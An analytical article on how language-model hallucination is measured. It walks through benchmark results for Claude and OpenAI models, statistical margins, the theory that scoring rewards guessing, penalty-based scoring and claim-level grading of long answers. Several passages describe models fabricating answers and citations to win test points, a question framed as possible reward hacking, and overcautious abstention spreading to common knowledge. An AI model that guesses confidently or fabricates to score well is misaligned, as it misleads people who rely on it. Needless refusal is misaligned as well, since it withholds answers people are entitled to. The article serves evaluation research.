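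A more recent gain came mainly from greater factual knowledge. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the card's results, lists three closed-book tests: 100Q-Hard, SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience. On 100Q-Hard, Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 39.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its score was about one and a half times that of Opus 4.6, although the summary describes it as nearly double.

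Mythos Preview was "unsure" on 12.9% of the questions and wrong on 27%. It therefore answered 69% of the questions it attempted correctly, for a net score of 33 points. Its AA hallucination rate works out at 68%, so although it knew far more than its predecessors, it still guessed wrongly about two times in three when it didn't know an answer.

The 19-point gain over Opus 4.6 is probably not due to chance. With only 100 questions, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points in either direction. A score of 60.1% isn't possible from 100 questions asked once each, so Anthropic probably asked each one several times and averaged the results. Averaging reduces the effect of variation in a model's answers between attempts, but it doesn't help if the 100 questions happen to suit one model better than the other.

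Developers have often changed their tests between system cards. By September 2026, for example, the section on factual hallucinations in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covered only AA-Omniscience. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on the benchmark's public questions, and it scored a net 0.57. This was slightly below its predecessor, Mythos 5, though within the margin of error, and above every other Claude model. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

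This is a smaller version of what happened with o3. The net score barely moved, so each extra right answer must have come with roughly one extra wrong answer. The two cancel out in the net score. A student revising for a quiz might accept that trade, but a pharmacist checking a dose would probably prefer the model that abstained.

A net score of 57 points is also compatible with any share of wrong answers from 0% to 21.5%. A model could get 57% of the questions right and abstain on the rest, or it could answer everything and get 78.5% right. The AA hallucination rate would be zero in the first case and 100% in the second. Rankings on the two measures can therefore look contradictory. In Artificial Analysis's own tests, *Behold Mythos!* reported, Claude Fable 5 came first on the index but only 15th on avoiding hallucination.

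Differences of two or three points between Claude models on this test are weak evidence of progress or decline, because chance could also produce them. If Anthropic asked each of the 600 public questions once, a net score of 57 would have a margin of error of 4 to 7 points, depending on how often the model abstained.

The public questions may also have been in Mythos 5.1's training data. Artificial Analysis released them in November 2025, and the training data runs to June 2026 and includes public material from the internet. Anthropic's account of the test doesn't mention a check for overlap. Comparing scores on the public questions with scores on the unpublished nine tenths of AA-Omniscience would be one way to check, because a model that had memorised the public questions should do noticeably worse on the others.

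Later in September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which it reports matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations. In November it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, with improvements in areas such as coding, reasoning and vision, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Such gains don't show whether a model guesses less. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that when Artificial Analysis tested Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, it scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience, but its AA hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%.

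### What short questions can show about fabrication

For a rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 points with 100 questions, 4 points with 600, 3 points with 1,000 and 1.5 points with SimpleQA's 4,326. A set of 100 questions can reveal a jump like Mythos Preview's, but not the smaller steps between most releases. If the public part of AA-Omniscience were spread evenly over 41 topics, each would have about 15 questions, far too few to show that a model has improved in law but not in medicine.

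Within those limits, the tests are good at detecting a drop in guessing. If two models answer the same questions and get about the same number right, the one that gives far fewer wrong answers guesses less on questions of this kind. Errors in grading or sampling could not plausibly explain the gap in wrong answers between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini.

It is much less safe to assume that a model guesses equally often elsewhere. OpenAI's o1 got 47% of the questions right on both of the company's tests, SimpleQA and PersonQA. It answered 44% wrongly on SimpleQA but only 16% on PersonQA, where it abstained about four times as often. Its AA hallucination rate was therefore 83% on SimpleQA and 30% on PersonQA. Perhaps o1 was better at recognising gaps in its knowledge of people. OpenAI also trains its models to be careful with personal information, so some of the abstentions may have been refusals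 to discuss a person. If the rate can vary that much between two such similar tests, neither figure is a good guide to how often the model invents something in an ordinary conversation.

The wording of the instructions also affects the results. A developer can tell the model that it may say "I don't know", warn it that wrong answers lose points, or do neither. OpenAI's InstructGPT tests, which included an "I have no comment" instruction, show that the effect can be large. A comparison between two models is fair only if both received the same instructions, and even then the gap may change under different ones.

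Short questions also leave a model less choice about what to include than most requests do. A model asked what year a bridge opened must give a year or admit that it doesn't know, but in a history of the bridge it can leave the year out without anyone noticing. However, the history may contain 30 other claims, each of which could be wrong. It is therefore hard to predict whether a model that does well on short questions will write more accurate long answers, and OpenAI left this open when it released SimpleQA.

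Finally, every question in these sets has a right answer. Users sometimes ask for things that don't exist, such as a summary of a book that nobody wrote or three court rulings supporting an argument that no court has accepted, and the only good reply is to say that they don't exist. SimpleQA's question writers would have had to reject such requests because they have no reference answer, so even a perfect score would not show how a model handles them.

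## Why scoring rules can reward guessing

OpenAI's o3 guessed far more often than o1, and a few months later gpt-5-thinking-mini guessed far less often than o4-mini. In both cases, the number of questions answered correctly changed much less. To explain why models guess at all, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the first stage of training leaves a model unable to tell some false statements from true ones, and that the usual scoring of tests then rewards it for guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give the most developed version of the theory in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in Nature.

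### Why pretraining leaves errors

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Kalai and colleagues show that this produces errors even if everything in the collection is true. They prove this by showing that generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them, because anyone with a model that generated only valid statements could also use it to recognise them.

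Let *V* be the set of plausible statements that are valid and *E* the set of plausible statements that are errors. The recognition test draws half its items from the training text, which is all valid, and half at random from *E*. The language model serves as the judge: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. If the judge is wrong on a share *m* of the items, the rate *err* at which the model generates errors satisfies

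*err* ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

In words, the model's error rate is at least twice the judge's, minus two corrections that are usually small. The first is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The second, *δ*, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and their actual share of the training text. If that gap were large, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions, so pretraining should shrink it.

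The factor of two comes from the judge's two kinds of mistake. The judge accepts an error only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. Each error makes up only half of 1/|*E*| of the test, so an accepted error adds at least twice as much to *err* as to *m*. The judge rejects valid statements when the model gives each of them a low probability. A calibrated model gives low-probability statements the same total probability as they have in the training text. The valid ones can receive a combined probability of at most |*V*|/|*E*|, so the rest must go to errors.

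A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the first correction is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. If the judge misclassifies 10% of the items, a calibrated model gives a wrong date at least 19% of the time.

### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but no pattern links people to their birthdays. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already studied such arbitrary facts, including what people ate for lunch last Tuesday. They found that a calibrated model makes up such facts at a rate close to the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data.

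The reasoning uses an estimation method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 birthday statements, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that the next such statement would concern someone new. A calibrated model therefore gives about 20% of its probability to statements about people whose birthdays were not in its training data. Nearly all of these statements are false, because the model has no information about the correct dates.

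The 2026 version adds questions and abstentions. If *s* is the share of training examples whose question is answered only once, *N* the number of examples and |*E*| the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, then with at least 99% probability

*err* ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

With *s* at 20%, 364 wrong dates and a billion examples, a perfectly calibrated model errs at least 19% of the time. With only a million examples, the third term grows to about 12 points and the guaranteed minimum falls below 8%. National capitals appear repeatedly, so *s* is zero and the bound is uninformative. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the 2023 bound, which drops an assumption about how evenly probability is spread over the facts, also becomes uninformative once the training set is large enough.

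Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training simple word-sequence models on 10,000 film facts at a time. Two of the researchers who developed the theory reviewed the paper. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. This smaller rise fits the bound because miscalibration rose too. When they repeated some training examples to make a model overconfident about them, hallucination fell by up to 40%. Better calibration and fewer false statements can therefore be conflicting goals, as they seem to have been in GPT-4's later training.

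The bounds apply to a model fresh from pretraining, not to a released product. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, says it is a misconception that hallucinations are inevitable, because models can abstain. The Decoder nevertheless ran the headline *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up*. The bounds also don't cover every kind of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for closed-domain errors, since a system can check an answer against the supplied text and discard it if it fails.

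The argument about once-seen facts explains only some errors. It doesn't explain invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations, because most publications are mentioned in several places. Kalai and Vempala say that invented references may have other causes, such as a model's limited capacity. Kalai and colleagues also suggest that the model itself may be a cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

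### Why a good test-taker guesses

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" when it doesn't, but Kalai and colleagues think that test scoring discourages this. On most tests, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. If the model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average, which is better than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. For example, guessing a birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

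If two models know the same facts, but one says "I don't know" when unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will have the higher accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including tests of programming and expert knowledge, and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a grader rates replies to real users from 1 to 10. The instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help and 5 or 6 for a fair one with problems such as hallucinations, so a made-up answer may also score higher there than "I don't know".

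Benchmark scores may shape models indirectly, because developers use them to help choose training data, algorithms and finished models. A method that makes a model abstain more readily then appears to make the model worse, and a few separate hallucination tests may not outweigh all the other benchmarks.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some school exams do. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*. A model that is right with probability *p* expects to earn

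*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

from answering. This is above zero only when *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). Call that threshold *t*. Solving for the penalty gives *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*), so a tester who wants answers only above a certain confidence can work out what to charge for errors.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty *L* | Expected score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
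| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80% sure should answer in the first three rows and abstain in the last. Giving partial credit of *t* for an abstention and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentives, because it only rescales the scores.

The net score uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer (the row with a penalty of 1), so any guess that is more likely right than wrong raises the expected score. Claude Mythos 5.1's extra right and wrong answers on AA-Omniscience roughly cancelled out in its net score. With a penalty of 3, each extra right answer paired with an extra wrong one would have lowered the score by two points.

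### Fewer errors without more knowledge

A developer can reduce a model's errors without teaching it anything. Kalai and colleagues demonstrated this in February 2026 using SimpleQA's questions and four models that were then at or near the frontier. They had each model answer each question twice and judge whether the two answers agreed. They kept the first answer if the model judged that they did, and replaced it with "I don't know" otherwise. The table gives their accuracy figures, along with the wrong answers calculated from the published net scores. The last column shows the share of withdrawn answers that had been right.

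| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after | Withdrawn answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 19% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 23% |

Errors fell by between a third and two thirds, and accuracy fell for every model, although the models' knowledge had not changed. A developer could make this result look like a large advance by reporting only errors, or like a decline by reporting only accuracy.

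Kalai and colleagues reran the comparison of OpenAI's two small models and again found the older one, o4-mini, slightly more accurate, at 20.6% against 16.0% for the newer one. When they told both models never to abstain, the newer model's accuracy rose to 21.8%, while o4-mini scored 20.2%. This one instruction eliminated the newer model's apparent deficit in knowledge, but it also raised that model's error rate from 20.8% to 76.7%.

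Under the threshold rule, extra abstentions help a user if the share of the withdrawn answers that were right is below that user's *t*. About 9% of the extra answers that the newer small model gave under instruction were right, so nearly every user is better off without them. Gemini 3 Pro's withdrawn answers were right about a third of the time. Someone who can check an answer in seconds might prefer to see those, but someone who will act on it unchecked probably would not. Kalai and colleagues draw a similar contrast between a made-up acronym and a wrong capacity limit for a lift.

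Abstention does the most harm when it spreads to questions the model could have answered reliably. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) warn that training a model to decline obscure questions often makes it evasive about common knowledge too. They add that claims of reduced hallucination often reflect a move along a fixed trade-off, in which the model makes fewer errors but also gives fewer useful answers. They suggest that developers show the whole trade-off, or at least show that the new model gives more right answers at the same error rate.

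### Can a model tell which answers are wrong?

The penalty helps only if the model has a usable estimate of its chance of being right. Yona and colleagues, of Google and Tel Aviv University, doubt that this estimate can be good enough. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help it choose which answers to withhold.

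Discrimination matters, and it is often measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence would score 0.5 and a perfect signal 1. Published results for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation with a score of 0.71, Yona and colleagues found that cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. The loss was about 28% at 0.85 and became negligible only at 0.95 or above.

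In the two-answer experiment, Gemini 3 Pro lost a smaller share of its right answers, 14%, but about 13% of the answers it still gave were wrong. Getting that error rate down to 5% would have meant losing more right answers, though the experiment doesn't show how many.

Yona and colleagues would rather models gave uncertain answers and said how uncertain they are, and would count only confident errors as hallucinations. This approach keeps useful guesses, but the tests described so far would give no credit for the hedging, because they mark a hedged wrong answer as wrong. Kalai and colleagues accept that their three verdicts are deliberately simple and that tests should eventually handle phrases such as "I would guess".

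A penalty for wrong answers does not prevent errors that the model is sure of. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that calibration alone cannot correct a false picture of the world. A model that is 95% sure of a falsehood will state it even when a wrong answer loses 9 points, and only better knowledge or a source to consult would prevent that.

There is also little direct evidence that incentives cause the guessing. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate them experimentally. Naboulsi put 900 questions to 12 versions of openly available models, taken from different stages of training. Citation fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training (the stages after pretraining) to 56.7% after it. The incentive theory would predict this rise,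 but it was not concentrated on the questions where Naboulsi had expected fabrication to be most tempting. Models that had learned to follow instructions might also supply citations on request. Naboulsi concludes that proof would require changing the reward during training.

### Do models respond to the penalty?

Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in the question. When they told the four models to abstain below 50% confidence, all four net scores rose, Grok 4's from 2 points to 22 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 43 to 46. The models abstained more at higher thresholds, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

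With the rule stated, the two-answer method also improved every model's score, even with no penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues take this as a reason for developers to adopt such methods. But in the no-penalty condition, they changed the method to have the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the improvement there doesn't show that abstaining no longer lowers accuracy.

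Smaller models respond less reliably to a stated confidence threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B abstained more as the threshold rose, but its abstentions depended too little on its own confidence. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the threshold at 75%, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. A high abstention rate on such a test may therefore reflect the wording of the prompt rather than any weighing of the stakes.

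Moon then trained one of these models, OLMo 3 7B, to answer or abstain according to confidence thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 30%, which was not used in training, the model answered 17% of the questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 50% threshold. At 75%, it answered only 1% and declined nearly all the questions for which its estimated chance of being right was above the threshold. When Moon added the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 93%. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the same instruction also undid its tendency to abstain.

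Other attempts have had mixed results. In the experiments that Moon reviews, one model trained by reinforcement learning with a stated threshold didn't respond to the threshold, and training that included an option to abstain sometimes produced models that always abstained. Training a separate model for each penalty worked better. Moon's own method also did better on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, which scored above zero at a 75% threshold it hadn't seen in training. These models are small, so a large developer might still get much better results.

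### Behaviour outside the test

Kalai and colleagues concede that users seldom say how sure they want a model to be. A model trained on questions with penalties for wrong answers might become more careful in general, or only when the prompt includes a penalty. An open-rubric test can't distinguish the two, because every question in it includes the scoring rule. The effect of one short instruction on Moon's trained model suggests that learned caution can be limited to very specific conditions.

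A more direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with penalties for wrong answers and one without, and compare their errors in ordinary conversations that don't mention scoring. None of these experiments did that, or checked whether a developer's next model guessed less after the developer changed its main benchmarks.

A model that followed every stated confidence threshold would still need a default for conversations without one. The theory can't supply this default, because the right threshold depends on how much an error would harm the user. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's published guidance for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't quantify the differences.

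## Long answers checked claim by claim

Most requests to a chatbot call for more than a date or a name. A reply about a medical condition or a historical figure may contain dozens of statements, most of them right and a few wrong. A single grade for the whole reply would not distinguish one error from many, so evaluators can split the reply into separate factual claims and check each one. OpenAI did this for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and found much larger improvements than it had on short questions.

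### From an answer to an error rate

The fullest description of the method, in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), concerns prompts from two public sets. FActScore consists of requests for biographies of notable people. LongFact consists of questions, written by a language model, that ask for detailed answers about specific objects, such as people or places, or about broad concepts. OpenAI took the prompts from these sets and used its own model o3 as the grader:

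1. The model under test writes a long answer to the prompt.
2. o3 lists every factual claim in the answer that is relevant to the prompt.
3. Another instance of o3 receives the claims in batches of ten, together with the prompt and the full answer.
4. It looks up each claim with a web browser and marks it true, false or unsure.
5. OpenAI reports the share of claims that are wrong, which is the claim-level error rate.

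Suppose an answer includes the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932 after six years of work, and its designer later built the town hall." This sentence makes three claims, and the grader might accept the first two and reject the third. The grader needs the full answer as well as the list of claims, because "it opened in 1932" can't be checked without knowing which bridge "it" is.

The response-level error rate is the share of whole answers that contain at least one error. It depends heavily on length. If an answer makes *n* claims and each has an independent chance *e* of being false, the chance of at least one error is

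1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

When 2% of claims are false, about 18% of ten-claim answers contain an error, compared with about 45% of thirty-claim answers. A model can therefore lower its response-level error rate just by writing less.

The claim-level error rate can reward padding. Suppose an answer about a bridge makes ten claims, one of them false, for an error rate of 10%. If the model adds ten obviously true claims, such as that the bridge crosses a river and carries traffic, the rate falls to 5%, but the answer still contains the same false claim. Counting only claims relevant to the prompt limits this effect, but false claims in asides may then go uncounted.

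The error rate is also uncertain because OpenAI doesn't explain in its description of the test how it counts claims marked "unsure". Suppose the grader marks 90 claims true, 4 false and 6 unsure. The error rate is 4% if unsure claims count as acceptable, 4.3% if OpenAI leaves them out and 10% if they count as errors. The choice matters most for obscure subjects, because the web has the least information about them.

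### How far to trust the grader

OpenAI also tested GPT-5 on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, using a grading model with web access to find major and minor errors. To check the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge claims it had extracted, and their judgments matched the grader's on 75% of the claims. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did, which gave OpenAI confidence in the grader.

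An agreement rate of 75% means little unless we know how many of the sampled claims were false. If 10% were false, a grader that approved every claim would agree with a perfect human checker 90% of the time.

The sample of claims that people checked probably contained an unusually large share that the grader had rejected. In this test, the grader found errors in between 4.5% and 12.9% of each model's claims, so in a random sample it could have rejected a claim that people accepted in at most about 13% of cases. The remaining disagreements, at least 12% of cases, would have to be claims that people rejected and the grader accepted. That fits poorly with a grader that mostly finds errors people miss. Including more rejected claims would be a sensible way to study disagreements, but it means that nobody can use the 75% agreement rate to correct the published error rates.

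The comparison also doesn't test how well the grader extracts claims. People judged claims that the grader had already extracted, so any claim it missed was checked neither against the web nor by the human raters. OpenAI reports no similar comparison for o3's grading of the FActScore and LongFact answers.

Whether the grader's mistakes distort a comparison between models depends on the kind of mistake. If it misses one false claim in five from both models and makes no other mistakes, both error rates come out a fifth too low, but the relative improvement is still correct. Rejecting true claims does distort the relative improvement. Suppose the true error rate falls from 12% to 4%, and the grader catches 80% of false claims but also rejects 2% of true ones. The measured rate would fall from 11.4% to 5.1%, an improvement of 55% instead of 67%.

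If the new model's errors are harder to spot, the comparison overstates the developer's progress. Suppose the old model makes 12 false claims per hundred and the grader catches 10, while the new model makes 8 and the grader catches 4. The measured rate falls by 60%, but the true rate falls by only a third. This could happen if a developer trained a model with a similar grader, as OpenAI did for GPT-4's closed-domain answers. OpenAI also aimed to reduce hallucinations when training GPT-5, but doesn't say whether any of the feedback came from such a grader.

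In the FActScore and LongFact tests, o3 was both the grader and one of the models tested. If it tended to accept its own false claims, its measured error rate would be too low, and OpenAI would have understated GPT-5's improvement over it. Web access should reduce this effect, since the grader doesn't have to rely on its memory.

### GPT-5 on ordinary ChatGPT prompts

OpenAI released GPT-5 as a family of models. The reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, succeeded o3, and the faster gpt-5-main succeeded GPT-4o. The first three rows below show OpenAI's published figures for the ChatGPT prompts, with web browsing enabled. The last row is an estimate based on those figures.

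| | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with a major or minor error | 12.7% | 4.5% | 12.9% | 9.6% |
| Answers with at least one major error | 22.0% | 4.8% | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Correct claims per answer | 7.7 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 5.9 |
| False claims per answer (estimated) | 1.12 | 0.34 | 1.01 | 0.63 |

The estimate of false claims per answer uses the number of correct claims per answer, *c*, and the claim-level error rate, *r*. If every claim is either correct or false, a share 1 − *r* of them is correct, so the number of false claims is *c* × *r*/(1 − *r*). For o3, the 7.7 correct claims are 87.3% of the total, which gives about 8.8 claims per answer, of which about 1.1 are false.

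The number of false claims per answer fell further than the error rate because the new models also made fewer claims. From GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, the error rate fell by 26%, while the number of false claims per answer fell by about 38%, from 1.01 to 0.63. If gpt-5-main had made as many claims as GPT-4o but kept its lower error rate, it would have made about 0.75 false claims per answer. Greater accuracy therefore accounts for roughly two thirds of the fall in false claims, and making fewer claims accounts for the rest.

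But shorter answers also leave out correct claims. The average answer from gpt-5-main contained 0.9 fewer correct claims than GPT-4o's and about 0.4 fewer false ones, so users lost more than two correct claims for each false claim they avoided. The tradeoff was much better for gpt-5-thinking, whose answers contained 0.5 fewer correct claims and 0.8 fewer false ones than o3's. The counts don't show whether the missing correct claims were useful, because a warning about a drug interaction and a sentence of padding each count as one claim.

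The share of answers with a major error fell even more. It was 78% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, and 44% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o. One explanation is that serious errors declined faster than trivial ones. If major errors are spread randomly across answers, they made up just over a fifth of o3's errors and about a seventh of gpt-5-thinking's. But the same figures would result if the new model's major errors were concentrated in fewer answers.

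Errors in a long answer often come in groups. If a model confuses two people with the same name, most of a biography may be wrong. A test of 1,000 answers with eight claims each therefore provides much less information than 8,000 independent claims would, and a margin of error based on the number of claims would be too narrow.

The 4.8% figure is probably the most useful of these numbers for an ordinary user. It means that about one answer in 21 from OpenAI's best model of August 2025, even with web access, contained what the grader considered a major factual error. Because the prompts were representative of ChatGPT use, this figure is closer to an estimate of everyday reliability than OpenAI's later results on harder prompts. However, it is more than a year old, and OpenAI has since replaced the model.

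### The same models without web search

Many programs that use OpenAI's models through the API don't give them a browser, so OpenAI also ran the FActScore and LongFact prompts with browsing turned off. OpenAI reported these claim-level error rates:

| Prompts | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 5.9% | 1.1% | 81% |
| LongFact, objects | 7.9% | 1.4% | 82% |
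| FActScore | 24.2% | 3.7% | 85% |

Answers about broad concepts had the fewest errors and biographies had the most. This fits the theory of once-seen facts, because an explanation of photosynthesis uses material found in thousands of texts, while a biography needs dates and places that may appear in only a few. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3 on all three kinds of prompt, with or without browsing, so the improvement can't come only from better use of search.

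The drop in errors can't be due to much greater knowledge either. On SimpleQA, also without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of the questions correctly and o3 answered 54%, so their recall of obscure facts was about equal. The share of wrong answers fell only from 46% for o3 to 40% for gpt-5-thinking, so the newer model still guessed nearly as often when a question required a specific answer. Yet in long answers it made less than a fifth as many errors per claim.

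The most likely explanation is that a model can leave things out of a long answer. In a biography, it can skip an uncertain birth year and write about better-documented parts of the person's life. OpenAI says it focused especially on hallucination in complex, open-ended questions, so it may have trained the model to be more selective in long answers.

The results for smaller models support this explanation, if the bars in OpenAI's chart follow the order of its legend. On that reading, gpt-5-thinking-mini also had an error rate of 3.7% on FActScore, although it answered only 22% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. A model that knows much less can match the claim-level accuracy of a larger one by making only the claims it is likely to get right. Its biographies may have contained fewer facts as a result, but readers can't check because OpenAI published the number of correct claims per answer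 for the ChatGPT prompts and not for these tests.

On the same reading of the chart, GPT-4o's error rates were 0.9% and 1.1% on the two kinds of LongFact prompt and 5.6% on FActScore. These rates are far lower than o3's and, on LongFact, slightly lower than gpt-5-thinking's. Much of the fivefold improvement would then reflect o3's unusually high error rate rather than an advance over all of OpenAI's earlier models. This problem doesn't arise with the ChatGPT prompts, where o3 and GPT-4o had almost the same claim-level error rate.

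The choice of prompts and grading can affect the measured error rate more than web access does. Without a browser, gpt-5-thinking made errors in 1.1% to 3.7% of its claims on the public prompts, compared with 4.5% on the ChatGPT prompts with a browser. Searching the web is unlikely to have made the model less accurate. ChatGPT users probably ask about messier subjects than those in LongFact, and the grader for their prompts had instructions to look for minor errors as well as major ones.

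### Smaller steps after GPT-5

In December 2025 OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 in a similar way, using prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations and a grader with web access. Aigazine reported the results from the system card:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

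By these figures GPT-5.1 was slightly worse than the model it replaced, and GPT-5.2 then more than made up the loss. Its claim-level rate was 47% lower than GPT-5.1's but only 27% lower than GPT-5's. (The 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking is also far below the 4.5% that OpenAI had published for the model four months earlier.)

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model in 2026, produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. It also produced 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on challenging conversations that users had flagged for factual errors (Peters, *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*).

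"Fewer claims" could refer to the number of false claims or to their share of all claims. In the GPT-5 results, the share fell by 26% from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, while the number fell by about 38%. If OpenAI counted false claims without adjusting for answer length, part of GPT-5.5 Instant's improvement could come from shorter answers.

### Three sets of difficult prompts

In August 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's system card for the update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), covers three sets of prompts. The table gives the approximate reduction in factual error rates compared with GPT-5.5 Instant.

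| Prompt set | Contents | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality-heavy | Prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts | 60% | 30% |
| User-flagged | Conversations in which users reported a factual error by an earlier model | 60% | 30% |
| High-stakes | Difficult medical, legal and financial prompts | 60% | Over 60% |

Luna, the cheaper model, improved about as much as Sol on high-stakes prompts but only half as much on the others. An average would hide this difference, which matters to buyers because a hospital would care most about the high-stakes result, while someone using Luna for general reference would care more about the other. The results don't show whether Luna learned more about medicine, law and finance or just became more cautious in those fields.

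A grading model with web access again checked the answers, and OpenAI measured both the share of claims that were wrong and the share of answers with at least one error. The second measure was stricter in August 2026 because it counted any factual error, whereas for GPT-5 it had counted only major ones.

OpenAI's summary doesn't specify whether the claim-level or the response-level error rate fell by "roughly 60%", and the two wouldn't normally fall by the same percentage. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims and the chance of each being false drops from 5% to 2%. The claim-level rate falls by 60%, but the response-level rate, the share of answers with an error, falls from 64% to 33%, a drop of only 48%. When the claim-level rate is high, long answers nearly always contain some error, so the response-level rate is slow to improve.

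Shorter answers alone can't account for Sol's 60% reduction in the share of answers with an error, unless the model left out mainly the claims it was most likely to get wrong. In the same document, OpenAI reports that Sol's answers on HealthBench, its test of answers to health questions, averaged 1,514 characters, about 21% shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's 1,922. If the answers on the hallucination prompts shrank by the same proportion and each claim was as likely to be false as before, the share of answers with an error would fall by at most 21%.

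OpenAI corrects HealthBench scores for length, because longer answers have more chances to satisfy the grading criteria. It lowers the main HealthBench score by 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and raises the scores of shorter answers correspondingly. It doesn't describe a similar correction for the hallucination tests, where length also affects the results. Publishing the number of correct claims per answer, as it did for GPT-5, would be a simpler remedy.

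### Why the rates don't describe everyday use

OpenAI warns that it chose these prompts for difficulty and that the results don't reflect how common errors are in actual use of ChatGPT. The aim is to provide "a sensitive research signal over time". The warning applies even to the factuality-heavy set, which comes closest to ordinary use but leaves out the many conversations in which facts matter less, such as requests to rewrite an email.

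Error rates measured on hard prompts can differ from those in ordinary use, and so can relative reductions. Suppose 5% of conversations resemble the hard prompts, and the share of answers with an error falls from 40% to 16% in those conversations but stays at 2% in the rest. The overall rate then falls from 3.9% to 2.7%, so a 60% reduction on the test becomes a 31% reduction in use. The overall reduction could also exceed 60% if the new model improved by more than that on easier questions.

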